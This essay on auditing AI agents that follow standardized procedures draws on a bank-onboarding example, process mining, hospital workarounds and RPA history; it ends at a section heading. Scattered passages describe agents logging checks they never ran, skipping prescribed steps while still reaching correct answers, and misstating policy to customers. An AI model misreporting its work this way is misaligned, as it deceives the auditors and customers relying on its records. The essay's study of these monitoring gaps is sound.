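# Standardizing workflows for AI agents and what it means for auditing them

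## What standardized workflows, agents and audits are

A standard operating procedure (SOP), or simply a procedure, is a written document that prescribes how to do a piece of work. It sets out the steps, their order, the rules for making decisions and the records to keep. Hospitals have procedures for registering patients, warehouses for inspecting packages, and banks for taking on customers. Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) built *SOP-Bench*, a collection of test tasks for AI based on such documents, and describe SOPs as a way of putting expertise and compliance rules into a fixed structure. Standardization means turning varied work into such a procedure.

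Organizations have long standardized work so that different employees would do it the same way. Many now also do so because they intend to hand the work to an AI agent. People disagree about how standardization affects oversight. It may make the agent easier to watch and check, or it may shift the agent's failures into parts of the work that the procedure never covered.

### A new customer in six steps

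Suppose a furniture importer applies to a bank for a business account. Before opening it, the bank has to find out whom it is dealing with. A simple procedure has six steps:

- (A) collect documents from the applicant;
- (B) check the company register;
- (C) identify the owners;
- (D) screen the company and its owners against sanctions lists;
- (E) score the risk;
- (F) approve, refuse or escalate to a human specialist.

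One execution of the procedure on one case, here one applicant, is a run.

The steps come from law as much as from habit. The European Parliament's summary of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation lists the duties of banks and other covered firms, which include identifying the customer and its ultimate owners, checking both against financial sanctions, and monitoring the relationship afterwards. Under the regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the amount of work depends on the risk. For a risky customer, the bank may have to ask where the money comes from and get senior management to approve the account. For a low-risk customer, it may wait up to 60 days after the relationship begins to verify identities. So a run in which part of step C comes after step F can be lawful and still break the six-step procedure.

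### Who or what does the work

Until recently, either a clerk or a software robot would do this work. Deloitte (2022) defines robotic process automation (RPA) as the automation of rule-based processes with software that works through the user interface, the same screens and buttons an employee uses. An RPA robot can copy the importer's company number into the register's search box and paste the answer into the bank's file. It contains no language model and does only what a programmer has specified.

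An agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a register lookup, a sanctions search or an email program. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto on governing agents in organizations, distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation executes a predefined workflow exactly as specified, while an autonomous agent assesses the situation and chooses how to act within limits. If a scanned ownership chart arrives in an unexpected format, a robotic process automation (RPA) robot will most likely stop. An agent might read the chart, ask the importer for a better copy, guess, or carry on without it. Companies want agents because they can respond in these different ways, but this also means that a supervisor cannot tell from the procedure alone what an agent will do in a given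 run.

Tacit work is the judgement, repair and coordination that people supply and that no procedure or record describes. A clerk does tacit work when she notices that three hundred other companies share the importer's address, or when she remembers that a colleague dealt with the same owner last year and asks him. Real procedures depend heavily on such work. Nandi and colleagues reproduce a page from a patient-registration procedure at a Texas health centre. Staff must verify the patient's insurance three to seven days before the appointment and again before check-in, but the page has no explanation of how to verify it or why to do it twice. Staff who know the job can presumably fill in these gaps, which Nandi and colleagues report are common in industrial procedures.

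### What a run leaves behind

The usual record of a run is an event log, a table in which each row is one recorded action. Only three fields are mandatory, according to *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025): an identifier for the case, the name of the activity, and the time. Anything else is a bonus. For the furniture importer the log might look like this:

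| Case | Activity | Time | Performed by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2041 | A: Collect documents | 09:02 | agent | 4 files |
| 2041 | B: Check company register | 09:04 | agent | active company |
| 2041 | C: Identify owners | 09:05 | agent | 2 owners |
| 2041 | D: Screen against sanctions lists | 09:06 | agent | no match |
| 2041 | E: Score risk | 09:07 | agent | low |
| 2041 | F: Approve, refuse or escalate | 09:08 | agent | approved |

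The ordered events of a single run form its trace, in this case ⟨A, B, C, D, E, F⟩. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) formally defines an event as a tuple *e* = (*c*, *a*, *t*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ), where *c* is the case, *a* the activity, *t* the time and the *d*s any further attributes. It defines a trace as exactly the events that share one value of *c*, and a log as a collection of traces. A log can therefore contain very little detail. With only the mandatory fields, the example's row for step D would show only that something labelled "screen against sanctions lists" happened at 09:06. Even the extra columns don't show which names the agent searched for.

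Process mining methods reconstruct or check work from event logs. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (Elkoumy, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two main uses with a small hospital log. In process discovery, an algorithm infers a model of the permitted sequences from the log. In conformance checking, an algorithm compares individual traces with a model. One patient in the log, who had flu, registered, saw a doctor, had a blood test and went home. The model allowed blood tests only for admitted patients, so the check flagged the test. The doctor may have had a good reason for ordering it, and the check doesn't assess whether the test was medically justified.

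Conformance is the degree to which a trace matches the procedure, and there are several ways to measure it. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) includes the condition that every required operation must both happen and appear in the log. The agent may screen the importer's owners with a tool that writes no log entry, which makes a sound run look defective. It may also log "no match" without having searched.

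People use these records for monitoring and auditing. Monitoring happens during a run, so a monitor can still halt case 2041 before the account opens. An audit happens afterwards and uses evidence to determine whether the work met stated criteria. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process and requires its evidence to be verifiable. The criteria can be a procedure, a law, a contract or several of these together. An auditor whose only criterion is the six-step procedure can pass case 2041 without asking whether the importer should have an account, while one who audits against the law has to ask whether the bank really knew who the owners were.

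### Two answers about what standardization does

On one view, fixing an agent's steps before the run makes departures visible, because the auditor knows what the trace should look like and can spot a missing step. If the agent chooses its own steps each time, the auditor has nothing to compare the trace with.

In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) provide the best evidence for this view, partly from a task very close to the running example. The task, from SOP-Bench, is a synthetic "know your business" procedure in which an agent checks a company's registration, licences, tax identity, owners and sanctions status, then approves the company or escalates the case. Schabert and Peters gave 90 such cases to each of four openly available models. In one condition, the agent received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server released one step at a time, and only after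 the agent had reported on the step before. When the agent had the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded, meaning that the agent reached the right result without carrying out the steps meant to produce it. This measure is loose, since it counts a run as ungrounded if the agent called fewer than half of the expected tools. With stepwise release, the share fell to between 0% and 8%. A supervisor who read only the final decisions could not have noticed this difference.

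*Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who manage business processes. The interviewees expected agents to improve compliance, among other benefits, and they wanted audit logs. None of them had practical experience with agents, so the interviews are evidence only of expectations.

The opposing view is that standardization moves failures into work that nobody records. On this view, a written procedure covers only part of a job, and the people who did the job supplied the rest. The agent receives only the written part, and the log records only the written steps. If the agent omits something that a clerk used to do unprompted, such as questioning an address that three hundred companies share, the log still shows every step and no sign of a problem. An auditor may even trust the run more because the record is so tidy.

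People who favour tighter procedures concede much of this. Schabert and Peters warn that a poorly specified procedure produces "consistent but wrong execution". They also cite older research on human organizations, in which strict checklists made work more consistent but made workers worse at catching errors in the checklist. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) built a method for judging agents on how they reach a result, but they acknowledge in *Beyond Task Completion* that it cannot detect violations of expert norms that nobody has managed to write down.

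Clerks did unwritten work that left no record even before agents arrived, so when a bank replaces a clerk with an agent, the log can look exactly the same even though nobody does that work anymore. Anyone who raises this objection also needs to explain how much the unwritten work matters for the job. It may matter very little for copying company numbers between systems, but it could be most of the job of working out who really controls a company. The disagreement is therefore largely empirical, and the answer may differ between procedures or even between steps of the same procedure. For example, the same bank could find it easier than before to detect skipped sanctions searches but harder to find hidden owners.

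### Conformance and outcome

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to separate whether the agent followed the procedure in a run from whether the result was right. The result is right if the bank approves a company it should accept, or if it refuses or escalates one it should not accept. The answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| | Outcome right | Outcome wrong |
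|---|---|---|
| **Agent followed the procedure** | The agent carries out steps A to F and approves an honest importer. | The agent carries out steps A to F and screens both owners on the register. They are stand-ins for a sanctioned person, whom nothing in the procedure would uncover. The agent approves. |
| **Agent did not follow the procedure** | The agent skips steps B to D because the application looks ordinary, and approves. The importer happens to be honest. | The agent skips step D and approves a company whose registered owner is on a sanctions list. |

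A conformance check compares the trace with the procedure, so it detects skipped steps but not a wrong decision reached by following every step. Both the honest importer and the importer with stand-in owners pass. An outcome check compares the decision with the correct one, so it passes the agent that skipped three steps and was lucky. Only the run that skipped the sanctions search and let in a sanctioned owner fails both checks. Using both distinguishes all four cells of the table, provided that the log is accurate and somebody knows the correct decision.

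The bottom-left cell includes workarounds, which are intentional and useful departures from the workflow, as well as lucky results. For example, if the register is offline and the agent gets a certified extract from the registry by email, it has departed from step B but still served the step's purpose. A conformance check flags this workaround just as it flags the lazy run.

Checking only the outcome misses many violations. Cao and colleagues re-examined runs in which three models, all since superseded, had acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes contained at least one violation, such as breaking a policy or misstating it to the customer. They define violations more broadly than skipped steps, so these figures do not measure the bottom-left cell exactly, but they suggest that a correct result is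 weak evidence that the agent acted properly.

Conformance checks also miss failures, and Schabert and Peters found an example by accident. In a warehouse task, the tool for validating barcodes was defective. It reported a match or mismatch based on whether the order number was even, which disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases. An agent that followed the procedure faithfully, as its step records confirmed, got 45% of runs right. The same model got 57% when it had the whole procedure at once and bypassed the tool. The runs that followed the procedure but failed belong in the top-right cell, because a conformance check would have found nothing wrong with them.

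In the know-your-business cases, a manager who tracked only outcomes would conclude that stepwise release made both Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 worse, while one who tracked only conformance would conclude that it improved both. Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four models, got 71 of 90 cases right when given the whole procedure at once, but 34 of those answers were ungrounded. Under stepwise release it got 54 right, all of them grounded, so its grounded correct answers rose from 37 to 54, but its wrong answers also rose, from 19 to 36. The result was far worse for DeepSeek V3.2, whose grounded correct answers fell from 37 to 35 while its wrong answers rose from 17 to 55. These are single runs on 90 synthetic cases with simulated tools, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. But forcing an agent through the steps clearly does not guarantee that its ungrounded correct answers will become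 grounded ones.

A bank opening an account has no answer key like the one that comes with a benchmark. It may learn years later that a customer was laundering money. If it wrongly refuses an honest importer, the importer goes to another bank and the error may never be discovered. Conformance is an unreliable substitute for the outcome because it fails in the top-right cell, where the unwritten part of the job would cause harm. It is still a tempting one, since the outcome is often unknown at the time of an audit.

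## Finding out how the work is done before writing it down

An auditor who judges an agent by whether it follows a written procedure depends on whoever wrote that procedure. The bank in the running example could write down its six steps in an afternoon from the regulation and an old manual. To learn whether its clerks really open accounts that way, it can read documents, interview the clerks, watch them work, or reconstruct what they did from event logs. These methods miss different things, so the bank will probably need more than one.

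### What documents, interviews and observation miss

Documents record what somebody intended, often in little detail. Löhr, Bartelheimer and colleagues, in *Forging the LongSWORD*, studied a maker of pressure-relief devices and an energy supplier in Germany. Both firms had only abstract process models, and the employees' routines showed more precisely what happened. Wijnhoven, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context*, had a similar problem at a medium-sized company, where incomplete models made it harder to find workarounds in the logs.

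Interviews reveal reasons, which documents and logs rarely contain, but people describe only the work they know about and are willing to admit to. *Prevent, Redesign, Adopt or Ignore* (Beerepoot and van de Weerd, 2018) shows how much effort it can take to find out the rest. Beerepoot collected data on one ward of a Dutch hospital over three months, wearing a nurse's uniform to avoid drawing attention. The plan was to learn the prescribed process from the team lead and then the actual one from nurses and doctors. But interviews kept turning into observation because staff wanted to show how they got around an obstacle, and Beerepoot had to keep going back to the team lead to ask whether something counted as a departure from the prescribed process. Six hours of interviews and sixteen of observation revealed twelve workarounds. The team lead hadn't known about some of them, so a bank that interviews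 only the head of its accounts department is likely to miss a good deal of how the work is done.

In one of the twelve, nurses sometimes recorded a check that never took place. Before a nurse gives certain medicines, a second nurse must check that the right patient is getting the right medicine. On this ward, the second nurse sometimes just gave the first a personal code to sign off the check. *The SWORD is Mightier than the Interview*, by van der Waal, Beerepoot and colleagues, describes the reverse at a urology clinic, where nurses did the check aloud but didn't register it because registering took too long. An auditor who compared only the records would wrongly conclude that the ward's nurses had done the check and the clinic's nurses had not.

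Observation catches things that people do but don't think to mention. But it is slow and covers only a short period, and people may stick closer to the rules when they know they are being watched. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) followed ten workarounds and found that some held steady while others changed suddenly or only temporarily. Workers seemed to adopt them because of an individual need rather than by copying a colleague. So watching two clerks for a week in March may give a wrong picture of how other clerks work, or of how the same two work in June.

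### Building a map from ten runs

Process discovery starts from records that the work has already left behind. Suppose that the bank's clerks opened ten accounts last month, and that the system logged the six activities from A (collect documents) to F (approve, refuse or escalate). The analyst groups the rows by application number, so that each group is one run, and sorts each group by time. This gives ten traces with three different patterns:

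| Runs | Trace |
|---|---|
| 6 | ⟨A, B, C, D, E, F⟩ |
| 3 | ⟨A, B, C, A, C, D, E, F⟩ |
| 1 | ⟨A, B, C, D, F⟩ |

Next, the analyst counts how often one activity comes immediately after another. B follows A once in every run, so the count for A → B is 10. E follows D in every run except the short one, so the count for D → E is 9. The full set is:

| Pair | Count |
|---|---|
| A → B | 10 |
| B → C | 10 |
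| C → D | 10 |
| D → E | 9 |
| E → F | 9 |
| C → A | 3 |
| A → C | 3 |
| D → F | 1 |

A process map, which specialists call a directly-follows graph, has a box for each activity and an arrow from each activity to any that came directly after it. This map shows two departures from the procedure. In three runs, the clerk went back to the applicant for more documents after looking into the owners, and in one run, the clerk decided without scoring the risk.

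A log with thousands of runs can produce too many arrows to read, so analysts usually hide the rare ones, which can make the map misleading. If the analyst hides arrows with a count below two, D → F disappears, and the map no longer shows the missing risk score. If the cut-off is four, only the straight line from A to F remains, and the map matches the written procedure exactly even though four of the ten runs departed from it.

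Because the map keeps only pairs of neighbouring steps, it also allows routes that nobody took. For example, the route A → C → D → F opens an account without checking the register or scoring the risk. Clerks went straight from A to C only on a second pass, when they had already checked the register. More elaborate discovery algorithms reduce this problem, but an engineer who turned the simple map into instructions for an agent would authorize a shortcut that the bank's staff never used.

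The map doesn't show why three clerks went back for more documents. Perhaps the ownership chart didn't match the register, or the first scan was unreadable. If a clerk phoned a colleague about one of the owners, the call left no event, so it cannot appear on the map.

### Why procedures leave work out

Gaps like these may be plain carelessness, which a more diligent analyst would fix. Several writers have argued that some of them go deeper.

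The idea that we can know more than we can tell is best known from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi's earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the rule that keeps a cyclist upright, but nobody learns to ride from being told that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A clerk who finds an ownership chart odd may likewise be able to give an interviewer the verdict but no usable rule for reaching it.

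Polanyi argued that people have skills they can't put into words, but his argument doesn't establish how much of any particular job consists of them. A machine may still be able to do what people can't explain. Software trained on examples recognizes faces very well, and an agent might learn to pick out the same charts that the clerk finds odd. But the written procedure can't spell out what makes a chart odd, so the auditor has no stated criterion to check the agent's judgement against.

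In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studies people using a photocopier with a computerized help system, whose designers had assumed that people's actions follow from their plans. Suchman argues that plans are necessarily vague because they have to leave room for circumstances nobody can foresee, and that people later describe what they did as if it had followed the plan, leaving out the improvisation. This is a problem for the bank, because its manual will be vague about how the work is done and its interviews may miss the steps that clerks improvise. For example, a clerk who says "I checked the register and then the owners" may sincerely have forgotten doing something else along the way.

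Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out detail because the traveller can also see the terrain. How far this applies to an agent depends on what the agent can observe. Unlike the photocopier, which was largely insensitive to its users' circumstances, an agent can read an unexpected document and change course. But an agent that receives four uploaded files can't see the applicant hesitate, as a clerk at a counter can, so its procedure has to contain more than the clerk's did.

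The richest evidence on the gap between documented and actual work comes from Xerox, where Suchman worked. *Design by Anecdote* (Orr and Crowfoot, 1992) reports that the company officially held that a repair technician only needed to know how to read and how to use hand tools, since the service documentation would direct everything else. The company recorded only the calls taken and closed, the time needed and the parts used. Orr, an anthropologist who had spent long periods with the technicians, found that they improvised with great skill and regularly exchanged stories about difficult repairs.

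Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells one of these stories from Orr's book. Xerox had improved a circuit board so that it no longer burned out when a part called a dicorotron shorted. Instead, the short made the machine shut down with an error code whose instructions never mentioned dicorotrons. If a technician let the machine fail often enough, a second code would sometimes appear, and the instructions for that code led to the faulty part. Two technicians spent four hours working this out. Xerox's records would have contained a long call and one replaced part.

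*Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (Brown and Duguid, 1991) concludes from ethnographic studies of workplaces that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from their manuals and job descriptions. The technicians were a favourable case for this general claim because their machines were unpredictable, new faults kept appearing, and users caused about half of the problems. The gap between written procedure and practice is probably narrower in routine clerical work.

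Xerox's later experience also suggests that much of the missing knowledge could be written down. In 1991 the company's researchers showed technicians an AI diagnostic system that had taken years to develop. The technicians replied that it covered only common faults, which everybody knew how to fix. The researchers then built a database called Eureka, in which technicians described a problem, its cause and its solution, and experienced colleagues vetted each tip. As Brand recounts, a trial in France compared 40 technicians with Eureka to 40 similar technicians without it. After two months, the Eureka group had about 10% lower parts costs and 10% shorter service times. These figures come from the people who built the system. The Canadian version later collected 1,900 validated tips.

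Technicians also had a reason to keep what they knew out of the manual. At Xerox, quality meant uniform service, which meant following the instructions. One technician avoided making notes in the manual because he feared he would seem to be giving non-standard service. He kept his tips for difficult problems on a separate "cheat sheet" instead. Because of the demand for conformance, inspectors saw the manual but not the tips that helped him fix the machines.

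James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes the same effect on a much larger scale. Scott calls a thing legible when an administrator can count and compare it from a distance. German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries made forests legible by planting a single species in rows and clearing the undergrowth. The first generation of trees did well, but later ones did worse because the soil had been nourished by undergrowth and dead wood that no inventory had counted. Scott's main cases involve states that could force their schemes on people, so they are little help in estimating how often a bank's six-step procedure will do harm. Auditing also requires some legibility. Still, the forestry case shows that records can look better than ever for years while the thing they describe gets worse.

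### Eight workarounds in a sixth hospital

Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, combined interviews, observation and logs. They began with 51 workarounds found through interviews and observation in five Dutch healthcare organizations. *Working around health information systems* (Beerepoot, Koorn and colleagues, 2019) had already analysed the power relations behind these workarounds. The researchers then went to a sixth organization, a hospital that admits around forty thousand patients a year. They took its official handbook for the records system as the procedure and considered whether each of the 51 workarounds could occur there too. They sorted the relevant ones into four groups, by whether the departure concerned the order of the steps, the time, the data or the person doing the work. A team of hospital staff and Beerepoot chose two from each group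 that looked feasible to trace in the data, and the researchers found all eight.

The study shows that logs can reveal several kinds of workaround once somebody knows what to look for. It doesn't show how many of the 51 workarounds a log would reveal. The team searched the sixth hospital's logs for only eight of them and found all eight, but it had chosen workarounds that it expected to be able to trace. Some of the other 43 may not have existed at that hospital. Neither eight of 51 nor eight of eight is therefore a detection rate. The study also doesn't report how often each of the eight occurred.

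Two of the eight concerned timing. Nurses at the hospital are supposed to measure patients' vital signs before the doctors' visits, by 9:00, and to enter them in the system immediately. For one patient on 1 October 2019 the log contains these rows:

| Registration ID | Activity | Time | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Recording | 08:00 | typed by the nurse |
| 89 | Registration | 11:04 | logged by the system |

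Beerepoot and colleagues counted a run as a workaround if its recording time was before 9:00 and its registration time was after 9:00. This run qualifies, with a gap of three hours and four minutes between the two times. The nurse had presumably written the values on paper and typed them in later. The reasons nurses gave for doing this included time pressure before the visits and a shortage of portable computers around 9:00.

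The result of a check depends on which time the analyst keeps. If the analyst keeps only 11:04, the nurse seems to have measured the patient two hours late. If the analyst keeps only 08:00, the run looks perfect, although a doctor who opened the record at nine would have found nothing in it. Keeping both reveals the workaround. But 08:00 is a round number that somebody typed three hours later, so even with both times, the analyst can't tell from the log whether the nurse measured at eight or measured at half past nine and entered the time the rule required.

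Another workaround concerned the data. On admission, a nurse screens each patient for malnutrition and gives a score from 0 to 7. If the score is 3 or higher, the nurse must order a dietician consultation, and the system displays a message advising it. Some nurses also ordered consultations for patients who scored below 3. For example, one patient scored 1 on 5 January 2020, and the log records a dietician consultation the next day.

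A strict check would flag this as a breach of the rule. The nurses explained that some patients need a dietician for reasons the score doesn't cover. For example, patients who have trouble swallowing and need tube feeding may score below 3. The nurses were correcting a defect in the rule, but the log records only the correction and not the reason for it.

The study's clearest example of a misleading conformance count also comes from malnutrition screening. The handbook puts the screening after admission to the ward, but staff sometimes did it earlier to relieve the ward nurses. One patient arrived at 15:39, had the screening at 15:48 and was admitted at 18:24. Suppose staff screen 70 of 100 patients after admission, 20 before it and 10 never. A hospital that counts only screenings after admission would get 70%, although 90% of the patients have been screened. A manager who acted on the lower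 figure might order staff to screen 20 people a second time. Beerepoot and colleagues point to a related gap in the dietician rule, where a count that starts from patients with scores of 3 to 7 leaves out everyone a nurse referred with a lower score.

For one of the eight, the data couldn't show whether an individual order was a workaround. In an emergency, a nurse may place a one-time medication order without a doctor. Nurses also did this when there was no emergency and the doctor was at home, in the operating room or unwilling to enter the prescription. Both kinds of order look identical in the log, so the researchers compared wards and flagged one-time orders on those where they made up an unusually large share of all medication orders. Their example is a morphine order at 16:42 on such a ward. It may well have been a workaround, but the method would also flag a real emergency there.

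### Ranking the strangest runs

All of this required a list of known workarounds. Van der Waal and colleagues devised the semi-automated workaround detection framework (SWORD) to search for unknown ones. Its 22 patterns may point to a workaround, such as an activity that repeats immediately, a single person performing every step, or a long delay between an event and its registration. Sixteen of the patterns come from earlier research and six from an analysis of 81 workarounds observed in healthcare. An analyst can apply 13 of the patterns without knowing how the work is done, while the other nine require specific knowledge, for instance that a patient needs at least two pain scores before discharge.

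Most of these 13 patterns turn each run into a number and measure how far it lies from the average, using the standard score

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the value for the run, μ the average over all runs and σ the standard deviation. If runs take three hours on average with a standard deviation of one hour, a run of eight hours has a score of 5. Sorting by score puts the strangest runs at the top, and the analyst takes those to somebody who knows the work.

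The Utrecht researchers later tried this on one week of logs from two departments of a university hospital. The logs covered 341 cases in the emergency room and 31 on a nursing ward for patients with disorders of the brain's blood vessels. Nine of the 13 patterns suited the available data. One medical specialist from each department reviewed the top-ranked cases in a 90-minute interview. They recognized 11 types of workaround, seven in the emergency room and four on the ward. Earlier case studies based on interviews and observation had each taken 20 to 30 hours of experts' time.

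The interviews were necessary because the rankings only showed that something was unusual, not why. In some emergency-room cases, for instance, the log had no entry for a nurse seeing the patient. The specialist explained that some of these patients had never been in the emergency room. It was the only place where staff could easily register a new patient at weekends, so they entered patients there to get them a number and sent them straight to a ward. Without that explanation, an auditor might have suspected neglect.

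Using so little of the experts' time also has drawbacks. The specialists were doctors, who found it harder to judge runs that involved only other staff, and nobody knows how many workarounds the search missed. It could not have found some of them. For example, nurses sometimes phoned the pharmacy to ask whether a prescription had arrived instead of checking the system, which recorded no event for the call or the answer.

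Outside hospitals, the patterns raised more false alarms. At the maker of pressure-relief devices, Löhr and colleagues applied 17 patterns, including two they had added. Seven led to confirmed workarounds and eight to oddities the firm's experts could explain in other ways. At the energy supplier, one pattern led to a workaround and five to false alarms.

Löhr and colleagues also identify a more basic weakness. A method that looks for unusual runs can miss a workaround that has become so common that it replaces the official process. If every clerk at the bank asks for a second proof of address, the request is part of the average run and scores near zero, but the agent's procedure must include it. An ordinary process map would show the request as long as the clerks log it, which is a good reason to draw the map as well as rank the runs.

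### Adopt, redesign, prevent or ignore

Once the bank has a list of workarounds, it has to decide what to do about each one. Beerepoot and van de Weerd distinguish four responses: adopt the workaround as the official way of working, redesign the process to remove the mismatch behind it, prevent people from using it, or ignore it. Van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues (2019) applied the same four responses to a supermarket chain in *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems*.

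The hospital examples call for different responses. The hospital could adopt the practice of screening patients before admission, which saves the ward nurses time and has no obvious drawback. It needs to redesign the dietician rule so that the advice accounts for swallowing problems and other clinical factors. On the ward that Beerepoot visited, a trainee doctor logged in every morning under a physician's name because the trainee account allowed little beyond viewing. The hospital could prevent this by policing accounts, but that would also stop the trainee's legitimate work. If it instead created a role for senior trainees, the work could continue and the log would show the right name.

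Managers may not choose so evenly. When Beerepoot and van de Weerd presented the ward's team lead with the twelve workarounds, he mostly wanted to prevent them, redesign the process, or both, and he never chose to adopt one. The article contradicts itself about nurses' paper notes, which he wants to prevent in one passage and chooses to ignore in another. These were one man's intentions, and the researchers couldn't check whether he carried them out. Still, someone responsible for a procedure will tend to see departures from it as faults, so the bank might want to include a clerk when it decides what to do about them.

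While people do the work, a workaround continues even if a manager ignores it, and the nurses go on referring patients who can't swallow. Once an agent takes over, an unwritten workaround continues only if the agent happens to improvise the same solution.

Workarounds can also depend on each other, so it is risky to remove one that looks wasteful. At the maker of pressure-relief devices, staff under time pressure used material for priority orders without booking it out of stock. This made the inventory records unreliable, so staff ordered extra raw material as a reserve. An agent that purchased strictly from the stock records would stop the extra orders and lower inventory costs. But it would also leave the next priority order short of material, and the purchasing log would contain no error.

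The dietician rule's failure would be even harder to notice. An agent that refers every patient with a score of 3 or more, and nobody else, conforms perfectly. A patient who scores 1 but can't swallow gets no consultation, yet the hospital's conformance figures improve. Automation of any kind can also lead to a loss of knowledge. If the nurses have left by the time somebody asks about the old referrals, the log will show a score of 1 and a consultation the next day, but not the reason for it.

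## What earlier software robots showed about automating fixed procedures

Organizations used robotic process automation (RPA) to carry out written procedures for years before they had AI agents. RPA robots did only what was written, so their history shows fairly well what a fixed procedure can do without people doing the work it leaves out. Auditors also developed a way to test fixed programs, but much of it depends on features that agents lack.

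### How a robot works and what it logs

Suppose the bank gives step B, the company register check, to a robot. A programmer records a clerk's clicks and keystrokes or writes an equivalent script. For each application in a queue, the robot looks up the company on the register's website and copies the field labelled "status" into the bank's file. If the field contains "active", the robot moves to the next application. If it contains "dissolved", the robot follows the branch the programmer wrote for dissolved companies.

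On a website, the robot can usually find the field in the page's underlying code. In some other programs, it has to take a picture of the screen and convert the image back into text. Alexiou (2020), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation*, argues that this method should be a last resort, since the data were already digital before they reached the screen. If the conversion misses a decimal point, an invoice for $1,000.00 becomes one for $100,000.

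Companies gave software robots the work that was easiest to automate. Oshri and Plugge (2021), in *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, studied KAS Bank in Amsterdam, which looked for transactional, routine, repetitive and standardized tasks and ranked them by feasibility and by their effect on service quality and customers. The bank eventually had five robots running 20 processes, including opening and changing accounts. *A framework to evaluate the viability of robotic process automation* (2020) uses similar criteria, such as structured data and few exceptions. These criteria favour work in which the written procedure covers nearly everything. Companies now want agents to do much of the work that failed such tests, so the trouble robots had with steps missing from the written procedure probably understates what agents will face.

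A robot's log typically has a row for each item, showing the time and whether the robot finished it. KAS Bank's robots also produced exception reports, which listed the items they couldn't complete. These records don't explain why the robot did what it did, but this hardly matters because anyone can find the reason in the robot's script.

### Four ways to fail

The best-known cause of failure is a changed screen. According to *UFO2* (2025), even a reordered button or a relabelled menu can silently break a script. *UFO2* may be biased on this point because it presents an agent-based alternative to RPA, but the six consultants interviewed for *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation* (Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel, 2024) also described changed screens and web pages as a problem. If the register removes its status field, the best outcome for the bank is that the robot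 stops. If the register puts a different field in the same place, the robot may copy that one into every file.

Unexpected input usually causes a more visible failure. At KAS Bank, a field that should have held a number sometimes contained letters, and the robot flagged the item for a person to correct. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) recommends that a robot log such an error and continue with the next item in the queue, so that one bad item doesn't hold up the rest.

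Following a rule is easier to automate than noticing that the rule no longer fits, or never quite did. *Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* describes a system that extracted follow-up dates from colonoscopy reports and entered them in patients' records. During validation, the robot made some wrong updates by using an older report and others by overriding a clinician's change. A nurse might have looked for a newer report without being told to. The developers added steps to the robot's procedure to check the clinical information.

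Finally, a robot with a wrong instruction repeats the error on every application that reaches it, whereas a clerk who misreads one company's status makes a single mistake. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) warns that a robot could delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. The repetition does help with repairs, because once an auditor has found one bad result and the branch that produced it, the bank can search for every other application that took the same branch.

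A person who reviews the robot's work may not catch these errors. Alexiou points out that people tend to accept a robot's output, especially when errors are rare, and that a thorough check means redoing the work, which removes the benefit of having the robot.

### How often robots fail

Kraus and colleagues repeat a figure from earlier literature that about half of robotic process automation (RPA) projects fail. A project can fail because it costs too much, so this figure isn't an error rate for individual runs.

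*Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control* (Průcha, 2023) provides better numbers, from 12 real processes, ten of them in banking. Two of the 12 had run for over two years and worked well. The other ten had only recently gone live and were causing trouble. Their success rates ranged from 19% to 99%, and seven were above 80%. Průcha chose these ten because they were problematic, so their success rates don't show how often an ordinary robot fails.

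Průcha also tested whether irregular timing could reveal a bad robot. One of the measures was the coefficient of variation,

CV = σ / μ

where μ is a robot's average processing time per case and σ the standard deviation. Across the 12 processes, the correlation between the spread of processing times and the success rate was as strong as −0.91. With so few processes, chosen for their contrast, the true relationship may well be weaker. Timing also can't reveal every error, since a robot that copies the wrong field takes about as long as one that copies the right field.

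In a trial run at KAS Bank, 20% of transactions were classed as exceptions. In the colonoscopy project, 22.8% of the 5,841 reports that were ready for the robot ended as exceptions, but most of these were cases the robot was right to leave alone, such as when a clinician had already updated the record or the patient was outside the usual screening age. An exception rate therefore measures how much work goes back to people, and it can be high even when the robot makes no mistakes.

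None of these figures gives the share of runs in which a robot finished normally but got the wrong answer. The IRS, the US tax agency, had a good opportunity to measure this. Its robot gathers information from government websites to help staff decide whether a vendor is fit and eligible for a contract, much as the bank checks the furniture importer. Staff used it 2,107 times in its first year. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), estimated that the robot had saved 2,740 hours and recommended using it more. The auditors did not validate the robot's accuracy against the manual process, according to a footnote.

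Even basic counts of robots and hours saved can be wrong. The US housing department (HUD) reported 14 robots in use and 13,644 hours saved a year. The HUD Office of Inspector General asked the offices that were supposed to be using the robots, and its report *HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023) put the true figures at seven robots and about 1,015 hours.

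### Robots that nobody watched

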